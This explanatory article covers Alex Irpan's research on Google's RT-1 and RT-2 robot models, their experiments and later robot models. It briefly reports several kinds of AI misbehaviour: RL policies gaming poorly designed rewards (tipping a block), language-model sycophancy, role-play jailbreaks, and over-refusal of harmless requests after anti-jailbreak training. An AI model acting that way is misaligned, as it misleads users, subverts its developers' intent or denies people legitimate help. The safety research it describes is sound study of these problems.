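# Alex Irpan's Work on Google's RT-1 and RT-2 Robot Models

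## Who is Alex Irpan, and what did he do on RT-1 and RT-2?

RT-1 and RT-2 are robot control models that Google researchers published in December 2022 and July 2023, respectively. Each turns camera images and a short written instruction, such as "pick apple", into movements of the robot's arm and gripper. Alex Irpan was one of 51 authors on the RT-1 paper and one of 54 on the RT-2 paper.

People who follow AI forecasts know Irpan for his predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that does at least 95% of economically valuable work as well as people or better. In August 2020 he published probabilities of AGI arriving by particular dates, and in 2024 he moved the date for a 10% chance from 2035 to 2028. Few people who publish such forecasts have, like him, spent eight years trying to get learned behavior to work on physical robots. He posts the forecasts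 on a personal blog that he has written in his spare time since August 2015. Irpan (2025) counted 93 hours of writing in the blog's tenth year, and only one post from that year with more than 1,000 views.

### Two ways to train a robot

A *policy* is the program that chooses a robot's next action. In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) write it as π(a | i, x₀…xₜ), the probability of each possible action a given an instruction i and the camera images so far. The robot carries out one action drawn from that distribution, the camera takes a new image, and the loop repeats until the policy ends the run or time runs out. A run scores 1 if the robot carried out the instruction and 0 if it didn't.

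In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the policy learns from such scores. It tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. The robot doesn't need demonstrations of the task, but someone has to define the reward, and the policy has to achieve some success by chance before it can learn.

In *imitation learning*, a robot learns from recordings of people controlling it. An operator steers the robot through a task while the system records the images and actions, producing a *demonstration*. The policy is then trained to give high probability to the operator's action at each step, by minimizing −log π(aₜ | i, x₀…xₜ) over all the recorded steps, where aₜ is that action. This is much like training a language model to predict the next word.

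RT-1 and RT-2 both learn by imitation. The RT-1 paper first states its goal in reinforcement learning terms, as maximizing average reward, but then trains the model only on successful demonstrations. As a result, RT-1 may never outperform the people who demonstrated the tasks, which Brohan and colleagues list among its limitations.

Both models make their predictions with a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind large language models. A transformer processes a sequence of *tokens*, small units that each stand for a piece of text, image or action, and computes how the tokens relate to one another. Once engineers represent a robot's movements as tokens, a transformer can choose a movement much as it would choose a word.

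### From reinforcement learning to imitation

Irpan worked on reinforcement learning (RL) before RT-1 and RT-2. One of his first tasks at Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups, was to reimplement a published RL algorithm, which took six weeks instead of the two or three he expected. His early papers include GraspGAN, which used generated images to supplement a small amount of robot data.

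In 2018 Irpan was second author, after Dmitry Kalashnikov, of the paper on QT-Opt, a reinforcement learning system that learned to grasp objects using camera images. QT-Opt uses a form of Q-learning in which a network learns to estimate how much reward will follow a given movement, and the robot makes a movement with a high estimate.

That same year he published the essay that made his name among RL researchers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) described the failures of "deep" RL, meaning RL with a neural network as the policy. It needs a great deal of practice. A leading Atari-playing system took about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach human-level scores on games that people pick up in minutes. Where an accurate simulator exists, older methods that plan ahead in it often do better. A poorly designed reward can teach the wrong behavior. When researchers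 rewarded a simulated arm for the height of a block's underside, the policy learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. Even with a sensible reward, training can settle on a poor solution, like a simulated runner that moves forward on its back. A policy that masters one setting tends to fail in the next. Results also depend too much on luck. Irpan trained a pendulum-balancing policy ten times, changing only the random seed, and three of the runs failed.

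Irpan still saw potential in RL when he wrote the essay. He said he would keep telling people RL couldn't solve their problem, but would also tell them to ask again in a few years. His suggestions included starting with supervised learning (training on known right answers) and using RL only to fine-tune the result. He also suggested transfer learning, in which knowledge from earlier tasks speeds up learning later ones, and he expected this to be the future once single tasks worked reliably.

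Two years later, Chen Tessler of the Technion replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had tackled most of the problems on Irpan's list, including the need for large amounts of data and the failure to generalize. Tessler may well be right about the algorithms, but robotics labs drifted to imitation learning anyway. Irpan (2024) says this is because imitation methods are easier to debug and researchers can tell early in a project whether they are working. He still likes reinforcement learning best, partly because it can exceed human ability, but he concedes that robots don't need to exceed human ability to improve on what they do now. A robot that matched its human operator in an unfamiliar kitchen would already be a large advance.

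His own research moved the same way. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper on imitation learning across many tasks, and in 2021 he was second author on BC-Z, after Eric Jang. "BC" stands for behavioral cloning, the plain form of imitation learning described above, and "Z" stands for zero-shot, which here means doing a task with no demonstrations in the training data. Like RT-1 after it, BC-Z aimed for a single policy that could do many tasks, including new ones, and the RT-1 team used it as a baseline.

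Irpan is listed second on both the QT-Opt and BC-Z papers, which don't order their authors alphabetically, so he probably did a large share of the work on each. The RT-1 and RT-2 papers do use alphabetical order, so his position on them doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

### What the credits show

Both RT papers list their authors alphabetically, and each has an appendix that groups them by kind of work. Irpan appears under the same three headings in both.

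| Kind of work | People named, RT-1 | People named, RT-2 | Irpan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations (in RT-2, training and evaluations) | 17 | 27 | named in both |
| Network architecture | 12 | 23 | named in both |
| Infrastructure | 17 | 23 | named in both |
| Leadership | 11 | 12 | in neither |
| Writing and figures | 10 | 14 | in neither |
| Data collection (in RT-1, with evaluations) | 16 | 10 | in neither |

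The headings are broad. In *RT-1*, "evaluations" includes designing the test procedures and running ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one ingredient to see how much it mattered. "Network architecture" covers the part that turns inputs into tokens, along with training and inference (running the finished model). "Infrastructure" ranges from data storage to simulation. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) has a slightly more specific appendix. Its architecture heading includes turning robot actions into tokens, which lets a model built for text control a robot arm.

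Irpan is the only person listed under all three of these technical headings in both papers. Neither paper states this, but a comparison of their name lists shows it. Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Yao Lu are also listed under all three for RT-1, as are twelve different people for RT-2.

This is a crude measure of breadth. The lists don't show how long anyone spent on each kind of work or who was responsible for each design choice. Irpan may have contributed a lot or nothing to how RT-2 represents actions as tokens; 22 other people are listed with him under that heading.

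Still, the credits suggest that Irpan had first-hand knowledge of these systems, including the experiments on which factors mattered, and this knowledge would be useful to a forecaster. But neither paper credits him with writing, so their claims about scale and generalization should be attributed to the team. A reader who wants Irpan's own view has to go to his blog.

### After the robots

In July 2024 Irpan began winding down his robotics projects and moved to the AI safety team at Google DeepMind. By then he had been on the robotics team longer than his last three managers. He had thought about leaving about three years earlier, but then his puzzle team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a contest whose winners have to write the next one, and writing it took up his 2022.

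Irpan left robotics partly because he was restless and partly because he expected software-only agents to work before general-purpose robots did. He says he always cared more about the agents than the robots. He expected that staying would mean spending more of his time on the boundary between software and hardware and less on the agent's reasoning.

Irpan's first reason for working on safety is that a system can easily optimize a different objective from the one its makers intended. He had made the same complaint in 2018, and the problem is the same as with the tipped block, but with higher stakes. He put the chance of AI wrecking everything at around 2%, which he thought was high enough to justify the work.

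Two papers show what he has done there. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, both from people who misuse AI and from AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. Irpan is listed second because the 23 core contributors are in alphabetical order by first name, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

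Irpan's share of the work is clearer in the other paper, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), which lists him and Alexander Turner as equal contributors. It addresses two faults of language models. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. A jailbreak is extra text, such as a role-playing story, that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The model usually behaves well when the same question comes without the opinion or the extra text.

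So the team recorded the model's good answer to the clean prompt, then trained the model to give the same answer when the misleading text was added. This is imitation learning again, using the model's own answers as the demonstrations. They compared it with a second method of their own, which trains the model's internal activations (the numbers passed between its layers) to match those on the clean prompt.

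Training Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to copy the answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over the test sets, the model answered 75.5% of those requests after this training, and 5.7% of jailbreaks succeeded. After the activation method, it answered 88.3%, but 38.1% of jailbreaks succeeded. The two methods did about equally well on sycophancy. Irpan and colleagues had expected the activation method to be either too hard to train or clearly better, and they say they were wrong.

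Irpan was apparently still at Google in March 2026. That month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sued the US Department of War for labeling it a supply chain risk, and a group of OpenAI and Google employees supported the company in a court brief. Irpan signed the brief in a personal capacity, as he explains in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (Irpan, 2026). His yearly retrospective that August doesn't mention an employer. In it, he notes with some dismay that most of his posts over the past year had been about AI, and adds that model misbehavior "does not feel handled" (Irpan, 2026).

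## How does RT-1 work, and what did its experiments show?

RT-1 has 35 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which made it small even in 2022. Most of the effort went into its data. Over 17 months, people steered 13 robots through about 130,000 demonstrations of 744 instructions. The robots came from Everyday Robots, another company owned by Google's parent, and each had one arm, a two-fingered gripper and a mobile base.

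Operators recorded most of the demonstrations in "robot classrooms", sections of mock counter modeled on one of the two office kitchens the team later used for testing. At the start of each recording, the robot drove to its station and gave the operator an instruction to demonstrate and directions for rearranging the scene. The operator then moved the arm with two virtual reality controllers while standing in sight of the robot.

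The 744 instructions cover fewer distinct skills, because Brohan and colleagues count each combination of a verb and its objects as a separate instruction. Of the 744, 337 involve moving one object near another, 162 taking something out of a container and putting it on the counter, 130 picking something up, and 84 putting something into a container. The other 31 cover opening and closing drawers, standing things upright, knocking them over, and a few other tasks, such as pulling a napkin from a dispenser.

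### One control step

Three times a second, RT-1 takes the instruction and the six latest camera images and produces one action.

Each image first goes through EfficientNet-B3, an image-recognition network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. The network outputs a 9 × 9 grid with 512 numbers for each cell, and RT-1 treats each of the 81 cells as a token. A separate language network turns the instruction, such as "pick apple", into a list of numbers, and extra layers inside EfficientNet use that list to strengthen some image features and weaken others. The image tokens therefore depend on the task before they reach the transformer.

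Six images at 81 tokens each would give the transformer 486 tokens. A module called TokenLearner reduces each image's tokens to 8, each a weighted mixture of the original 81, so the transformer receives only 48.

The transformer then sets 11 action variables. Seven control the arm's movement in three directions, its rotation about three axes, and how far its gripper opens. Three control the base. The last determines whether the robot moves its arm, moves its base or ends the run. RT-1 divides the range of each variable into 256 equal bins, and the transformer gives every bin a probability.

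Suppose, using made-up bounds, that the gripper can move up to 10 cm backward or forward in one step. Each of the 256 bins is then 20/256 cm wide, or about 0.8 mm. If the operator moved the gripper 3 cm forward, that movement maps to (3 + 10)/20 × 256 = 166.4, which falls in bin 166, counting from zero. Training raises the probability of bin 166 for those images and that instruction. If the model chooses bin 166 when the robot later runs, a move to the middle of the bin is 3.008 cm, so the rounding error is less than a tenth of a millimeter.

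Dividing movements into bins worked much better than the usual alternative. When Brohan and colleagues had the model predict a bell curve over continuous values instead, success fell from 97% to 68% on familiar instructions and from 76% to 43% on new ones. They attribute this to people doing the same task in different ways. If half the operators reach around a can to the left and half to the right, bins let the model give both movements a high probability, whereas a bell curve has only one peak, which may fall in the middle, where the can is.

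RT-1 chooses its 11 bins independently, so in principle it could combine part of one plan with part of another. The team also tried making each choice depend on the ones before it. That version did slightly worse on most tests and took more than twice as long to run.

### Why the model is so small

RT-1 had to run quickly, because a robot arm that pauses for seconds between movements is hardly usable. People took two to four seconds to carry out the instructions, and the team wanted the robot to be almost as fast, which they decided required at least three actions a second. After allowing for the camera and other delays, the network had less than 100 milliseconds to compute each action.

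The time limit ruled out very large models. Gato, a general-purpose transformer that DeepMind had published earlier in 2022, has 1.2 billion parameters in its original form and needed 1.9 seconds per action on the robot. TokenLearner speeds up RT-1 by a factor of 2.4, and reusing the tokens of images it has already processed speeds it up by another factor of 1.7. The finished network takes 15 milliseconds, so the time limit probably left room for more than RT-1's 35 million parameters.

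### Results against Gato and BC-Z

The team ran more than 3,000 trials on real robots. They compared RT-1 with Gato and with BC-Z, Irpan's earlier imitation model, after retraining both on RT-1's data, so the comparison is between model designs, not datasets. They shrank Gato to 37 million parameters to run it on the robot, so Gato's scores don't show what the full-size model could do.

| Test | RT-1 | Gato (shrunk) | BC-Z |
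|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the training data | 97% | 65% | 72% |
| New instructions | 76% | 52% | 19% |
| Distracting objects on the counter | 83% | 43% | 47% |
| New backgrounds | 59% | 35% | 41% |

The 97% success rate was measured on a sample of about 200 instructions, although the paper's introduction applies it to "over 700". The "new" instructions combined verbs and objects that had appeared separately in the training data. "Pick orange" was new, but the data included other instructions about oranges and instructions to pick up other things. In the distractor test, RT-1's success rate fell from 100% to 64% when the target, a Coke can, was partly hidden. The background test used a patterned tablecloth and an unfamiliar kitchen.

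A larger version of BC-Z, with about as many parameters as RT-1, succeeded more often than the original on new instructions (43%) but less often on familiar ones (56%) and with distractors (23%). Adding parameters alone wasn't enough for BC-Z to match RT-1.

Some of these samples are very small. The paper's main text gives 21 new instructions and its appendix lists 53, but the scores are consistent with 21 trials, with 16 successes for RT-1, 11 for Gato and 4 for BC-Z. The 95% confidence interval for RT-1's true success rate is then roughly 55% to 89%. Chance could plausibly explain RT-1's lead over Gato on this test, but not its lead over BC-Z.

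Longer jobs are harder because errors compound. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish ten steps only 35% of the time. To test longer jobs, the team used SayCan, an earlier Google system that Irpan also worked on. SayCan uses a language model to break a request such as "bring me two different sodas" into short steps. The 15 requests in the test needed 9.6 steps on average, of which 2.4 involved handling an object.

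With RT-1 carrying out the steps, the robot completed 67% of the requests in the kitchen that the classrooms copied, and 67% in a second kitchen with a different layout. With BC-Z, it completed 53% in the first kitchen and 13% in the second, and with Gato, 33% and 0%. The result in the second kitchen is more impressive, since RT-1 beat BC-Z by only two requests out of 15 in the first.

### Adding data from simulation and another robot

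Real demonstrations are slow to collect, so the team tested whether RT-1 could also learn from other sources. They first added 518,000 simulated runs of a robot picking up objects that didn't appear in the real data. In tests on a real robot, success at picking up real versions of those objects rose from 23% to 87%, while success with the original objects slipped from 92% to 90%. The model also got better at moving the new objects next to other things, a task it hadn't practiced with them even in simulation, but its success rate rose only from 7% to 33%.

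The other test reused 209,000 successful grasps from Irpan's earlier QT-Opt project, in which a different robot, a fixed Kuka arm, picked objects out of a bin. Brohan and colleagues converted the Kuka's movements into RT-1's action format, labeled every grasp "pick anything", and mixed one part Kuka data with two parts of their own. They then gave RT-1's robot a similar bin, colored its gripper gray, and added wires to make it look more like the Kuka.

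Adding Kuka data to RT-1's training raised its success at bin-picking from 22% to 39% and lowered its performance on the original tasks by only two points. A model trained on the Kuka data alone scored 0% on both. The Kuka recordings seem to have given the model experience of cluttered bins, which it could use only once it had learned from other data how to move its own arm. The gain is probably real, since the scores are consistent with 16 successes in 72 trials before and 28 in 72 after, but 39% is still a poor success rate for picking up any object from a bin.

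### Does diversity matter more than quantity?

Brohan and colleagues conclude that data diversity is "more essential" than data quantity. They retrained RT-1 on reduced datasets. To cut quantity, they capped demonstrations per instruction at 200, 100 or 50, keeping every instruction. To cut diversity, they dropped the quarter of instructions with the fewest demonstrations, which removed only 3% of the data.

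| Training data | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Distractors | Backgrounds | Average of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 76% | 83% | 59% | 73% |
| 51% of data, all instructions | 71% | 52% | 39% | 59% | 50% |
| 37% of data, all instructions | 55% | 57% | 35% | 47% | 46% |
| 22% of data, all instructions | 59% | 14% | 31% | 41% | 29% |
| 97% of data, 75% of instructions | 86% | 67% | 42% | 53% | 54% |

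The best argument for their conclusion comes from comparing how much generalization fell per demonstration removed. The dropped quarter contained about 186 instructions with some 4,000 demonstrations, or around 20 each, and removing it lowered average generalization by 19 points. The cap of 200 removed roughly 64,000 demonstrations and lowered it by 23 points. By that measure, removing a demonstration of a rare instruction lowered generalization more than ten times as much as removing one of a common instruction.

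The rest of the table is less clear. The model with fewer instructions did slightly better on average than the one with half the data, and better on new instructions (67% against 52%), where varied instructions should help most. Nearly three quarters of its lost points came from the distractor test, which uses three instructions, all involving a Coke can. It isn't obvious why dropping rare instructions would make a Coke can harder to pick out of clutter.

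The trend is uneven too. Cutting the data from 51% to 37% of the full set raised the score on new instructions, and cutting it from 37% to 22% raised the score on familiar ones. The rise on new instructions was only one extra success in 21 trials. The ablation supports collecting many kinds of demonstration rather than more of the same kind, but it's weak evidence that diversity matters more than quantity in general.

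The RT-1 paper also contains little evidence about the effect of model size. The team tried only one smaller RT-1, whose size the paper gives as 21 million parameters in one place and 25 million in another. It scored 8 points lower than the full model on familiar instructions and 14 points lower on new ones. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a scaling law, which describes how performance changes over a range of sizes. Removing the ImageNet pretraining hurt performance more than shrinking the model did, lowering the score on new instructions by 33 points.

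### What later studies found

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* They took a dataset of over a million demonstrations from one type of two-armed robot and drew three training sets from it, each a tenth of its size. The first sampled demonstrations from every task, the second kept only the tenth of tasks most relevant to the final test, and the third kept only a tenth of the scenes, such as particular counters and tables. They trained a model on each set, then gave every model the same further training on four test tasks, including folding shorts and making a sandwich.

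The model trained on the full variety of tasks scored 0.46, on a scale where 1 means completing every action. The model trained on fewer tasks scored 0.36, and the one trained on fewer scenes scored 0.33. The full-variety model scored highest even though its training data contained fewer examples of the skills in the test. This is better evidence than RT-1's because the amount of data stayed fixed while its variety changed.

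Shi and colleagues also found that quantity still matters when variety is high. The score rose from 0.28 with no pretraining to 0.53 with 250,000 demonstrations and 0.58 with a million. They fit the shortfall from a perfect score with a power law, 1.24 × N^−0.08, where N is the number of demonstrations. With an exponent that small, halving the remaining shortfall would take several thousand times as much data. The fit uses only four points, too few to support a forecast that far out, but it suggests that collecting more of the same mixture would be an inefficient way to perfect these tasks.

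Some variety in the data hurt performance. Operators work at different speeds, so the same image can precede a large movement in one recording and a small one in another. Evening out these speeds raised the score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as collecting 2.5 times the data.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) shows where extra demonstrations stop helping. A group at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 real-world trials, mainly on pouring water and placing a computer mouse. They varied the number of rooms, objects and demonstrations separately. With 8, 16 and 32 room-object pairings, performance leveled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pairing. Adding rooms and objects kept improving performance. A larger image network also improved the score,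 but a larger network for producing the movements didn't. Each policy learned a single task, so the study can't show whether adding instructions helps, which RT-1's ablation was meant to measure.

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello et al., 2025) did vary the number of tasks. An ordinary imitation policy trained on 150 demonstrations of 50 tasks did about as well as one trained on 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks, though the tasks differed. Dreczkowski and colleagues also built a system that finds the most similar past demonstration, lines up the gripper with the object and replays the recorded movement. It learned 1,000 tasks from one demonstration each, collected in 17 hours, and succeeded 78% of the time. It can't correct itself once the replay starts, and they expect ordinary imitation to overtake it given enough data. Still, RT-1's roughly 175 demonstrations per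 instruction reflect its method as much as the difficulty of its tasks.

Newer work mostly agrees that variety in training data helps. In *Choose What to Manipulate (2026)*, which compares 76 policies, training on more kinds of object helped at every amount of data, though with diminishing returns. For *Real2Worlds2Real (2026)*, researchers taught a robot to stack cups in simulation. Adding demonstrations in the same simulated worlds eventually stopped improving performance, but adding worlds kept improving it even when the total number of demonstrations was fixed. Adding corrections recorded after the policy's own failures also raised performance past the plateau, so a plateau may mean that the demonstrations lack the situations in which the robot goes wrong.

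*Physical AI (2026)*, a broad survey, says the most consistent finding in this research is that data diversity helps more than volume, but warns that controlled studies are rare and that nobody has established the best model size for a given amount of robot data. It also reports that the company Generalist AI trained models on over 270,000 hours of robot data. Models with around a billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. The company measured errors in predicting actions, which are a poor guide to whether a robot completes its task. But if the pattern also holds for success rates, a model as small as RT-1 would be unlikely to show the benefits of very large datasets.

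### The limits of RT-1

Brohan and colleagues suggest that training in a much greater variety of environments could make RT-1 more robust to new surroundings, a suggestion that fits the later results. They also say that the model can combine familiar verbs and objects in new ways but can't produce a motion that nobody demonstrated. They add that its many tasks require little dexterity, and that it may never perform them better than its demonstrators.

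## How does RT-2 work, and what did training on web data add?

RT-1 learned mainly from its demonstrations, so it often failed with objects and places that weren't in them. Recording enough demonstrations to cover everything in a home or office would take far too long. For RT-2, the team started with models that had already learned from a vast number of web images and captions.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a photograph. Brohan and colleagues trained two of Google's VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, to output robot movements as well. They called the result a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a name other labs have since adopted. The robot data came from RT-1, and every model in their comparisons was trained on the same demonstrations.

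### Writing movements as text

RT-2 keeps RT-1's division of each movement into 256 bins but writes the bin numbers as text. The model receives a camera image and a question such as "what action should the robot take to pick apple?" and answers with eight numbers. In one example, the instruction is "I'm hungry", the plan is to pick up a chocolate bar, and the action is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".

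The bins run from 0 to 255, so a number near 128 means almost no movement. The table decodes the example using made-up limits of 10 cm of gripper movement and 90° of rotation per step, in either direction.

| Number | What it controls | Meaning in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to end the run | Probably "keep going" |
| 128 | Position, first axis | Almost no movement |
| 124 | Position, second axis | 2.7 mm in the negative direction |
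| 136 | Position, third axis | 6.6 mm in the positive direction |
| 121 | Rotation, first axis | 5° in the negative direction |
| 158 | Rotation, second axis | 21° in the positive direction |
| 111 | Rotation, third axis | 12° in the negative direction |
| 255 | Gripper | One end of its range |

Brohan and colleagues don't define the values of the first number, but 1 probably doesn't mean "stop", since all their sample actions start with it. They dropped RT-1's three numbers for driving the base.

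PaLI-X has a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the team could use those tokens for the bins. PaLM-E doesn't, so they reassigned its 256 least used tokens to the bins. Neither network needed new parts. Training still consists of predicting the next token, which on robot data amounts to the same imitation learning as in RT-1. Unlike RT-1, RT-2 outputs its numbers one at a time, each depending on the ones before.

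When the prompt asks for a robot action, RT-2 can choose only from the valid action tokens. Without this restriction, it might answer with a word, which the arm can't carry out. For ordinary questions, it can use its full vocabulary.

### Training and running a very large policy

A VLM fine-tuned only on robot data can forget some of what it learned from the web. To address this, the team used *co-fine-tuning*, which continues the model's training on captioning and answering questions about images while it learns to control the robot. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. Most of the rest came from a billion image-text pairs that Google had selected from 10 billion pairs in 109 languages.

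The largest RT-2 has 55 billion parameters, nearly 1,600 times as many as RT-1, and was too large to run on the robot itself. The team ran it on Google's AI chips in a data center, and the robot queried it over the network. The model produced one to three actions a second, so at its slowest it was below the three a second that the team had required of RT-1. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five actions a second.

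### Results on unfamiliar objects and places

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials. The table gives success rates on tasks from the robot data and on three kinds of unfamiliar situation. The rate for each unfamiliar kind is the average of an easy set and a hard set.

| Model | Familiar tasks | New objects | New backgrounds | New environments | Average of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
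| RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55B) | 91% | 66% | 72% | 49% | 62% |
| RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12B) | 93% | 80% | 73% | 35% | 62% |
| MOO | 75% | 53% | 40% | 11% | 35% |
| RT-1 | 92% | 37% | 40% | 20% | 32% |

Web data made no visible difference on familiar tasks, where RT-1's success rate was already close to the maximum, but it roughly doubled the success rate on unfamiliar ones. MOO, an earlier Google system, also uses a VLM, but only to mark the target object in the image for a policy much like RT-1. On average, MOO did hardly better than RT-1, which suggests that RT-2's gain came from building the policy out of the VLM and not just from using one to find objects.

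The tests mostly involved picking up and moving objects. In the hardest environment, an office desk with monitors and a stapler, both versions of RT-2 still failed about two thirds of the time.

### What "emergent" means here

Brohan and colleagues call a capability *emergent* if it was absent from the robot data and came from web pretraining. A typical example is following the command "Move apple to 3," for which RT-2 had to combine examples of moving apples from the robot data with numerals from the web data. The term doesn't cover new movements, which the team didn't expect web data to teach. Language model researchers often use the word differently, for abilities that appear only above a certain model size.

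The team tested this with 38 instructions, running each one five times per model.

| Kind of test | Example | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) | RT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | "push coke can on top of heart" | 82% | 36% | 16% |
| Reasoning | "move apple to cup with same color" | 46% | 43% | 16% |
| Recognizing people | "move coke can to person with glasses" | 53% | 43% | 20% |
| Average | | 60% | 40% | 17% |

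With 190 trials per model, chance can't explain the gap between 60% and 17%. The evidence for some of the finer comparisons is much weaker. Brohan and colleagues attribute the PaLM-E version's better arithmetic results to its pretraining, but its lead was seven successes to five, with 20 trials each (35% to 25%).

The researchers also trained a version of RT-2 to write a short plan before each action, as in the chocolate bar example. This version chose a rock when asked for an improvised hammer, and an energy drink for someone who was tired. The researchers report these as demonstrations, without success rates.

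### Pretraining, web data and size

RT-2 differs from RT-1 in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, Brohan and colleagues trained five versions of the PaLI-X model and tested them in the same kinds of unfamiliar situations.

| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, without web pretraining | 9% | not tested |
| Web pretraining, then robot data only | 42% | 52% |
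| Web pretraining, then co-fine-tuning | 44% | 63% |

Pretraining had the largest effect, adding 33 points at the smaller size. Without it, the 5-billion-parameter model did much worse than RT-1, which had some image pretraining and scored 32% with less than a hundredth of the parameters. A large network trained only on RT-1's demonstrations seems to do worse than a small one.

The evidence for co-fine-tuning is more mixed. It added 11 points to the large model's average success rate but only 2 to the small model's. The small model's success rate rose from 24% to 60% with easy new objects but fell from 50% to 29% against hard new backgrounds.

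The larger model scored 10 points higher than the smaller one without co-fine-tuning and 19 points higher with it. As with RT-1, two sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. The smaller model also trained for 270,000 steps and the larger one for 80,000 at the same batch size, so the smaller one saw more than three times as many examples. That extra training could have helped it or made it overfit the robot data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

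The PaLM-E version, with 12 billion parameters, matched the 55-billion-parameter model's average. But it had an advantage, because PaLM-E's original pretraining included robot images for planning tasks that could resemble the test scenes, although it included none of the movements. The experiments strongly support pretraining on web data. They also support using larger models, but they don't show how much each increase in size helps.

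### RT-2's limits, and what later models changed

Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 learned no new motions from the web. It couldn't wipe with a towel or use tools, and it did poorly at folding a towel or picking something up by its handle. In tests with a different robot that pushed objects around a table, it went to the right object but let a pen roll off the edge. The team also warned that the computation needed to run such large models could become a major bottleneck.

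Researchers first tried to widen the range of motions by sharing data. In October 2023, Google DeepMind and academic partners published Open X-Embodiment, which pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. A version of RT-2 trained on part of this dataset did about three times as well as the original on skills found only in other robots' recordings. Google continued this approach in later models, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a method called Motion Transfer that helps a single model learn from several types of robot.

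The most detailed recent evidence comes from *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that shares eight authors with RT-2. *π0.7* describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, trained on data from many robots, videos of people, web data and robots' own runs, including failures. Each run is labeled with its speed, its quality and where the robot made mistakes. At run time, the operator asks the model for a fast, top-quality run with no mistakes.

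Shi and colleagues had found that uneven operator speeds hurt performance, and the labels help with this. Ai and colleagues trained eight models to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their demonstrations, each with and without labels. Adding worse demonstrations kept improving the model when it had labels, but could make it worse when it didn't.

They also tested the effect of data diversity more cleanly than the RT-1 work had. Removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

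In one experiment, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, though all its folding demonstrations came from other robots, mostly lighter ones with differently shaped arms. People steering the light arms usually tilt the gripper to grasp the cloth, but on the large arms the model grasped from straight above, which suits those arms better. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also folding shirts with those arms for the first time. The operators controlled the arms remotely, so this doesn't mean that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand.

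The model also wiped headphones with a cloth and pressed the plunger of a French press, though nobody had set out to collect data for either task. RT-2's limit on new motions has clearly loosened, but it is hard to say how far, because Ai and colleagues warn that their dataset is too large for them to be sure which tasks are new to the model.

Videos of people may also help, as the RT-2 team had hoped. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that as robot models scale up, they become able to learn from such videos.

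RT-2 could not fold a towel. π0.7 can fold laundry, make espresso, build boxes and peel vegetables, and it often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data. Part of this skill came from reinforcement learning (RL). The company had used RL to train specialist models for espresso, laundry and boxes, then included their runs in π0.7's training data. π0.7 roughly matched the specialists, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour than they did. Using RL to improve a policy that first learned by imitation is close to what Irpan recommended in 2018. It also offers a way to reduce RT-1's dependence on the skill of its demonstrators.

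π0.7 is less than a tenth the size of the largest RT-2, and most of its robots receive 50 commands a second. The network plans 50 steps at once, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new plan, so the network needs to make only two or three plans a second. A smaller network of 860 million parameters generates the movements as continuous values, using a method that, unlike the bell curve RT-1's designers tried, can represent several good options at once. Training for the main network still includes writing actions as tokens.

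Web pretraining remains standard, but the pretrained model doesn't have to write text. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies on 50 simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task in each of two settings. One design scored 90% with a vision-language model as its base and 91% with a video generator. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 scored 80%.

### What robots can do in late 2026

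The best models can now do many household and factory tasks they have trained on, and some short ones they haven't. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid's whole body. Constantin (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that the model's dexterity still lagged.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November, and Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's Chinese news report *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the results. Compared with the earlier model, success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Across task types, success rates rose by a relative 30% to 100%, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

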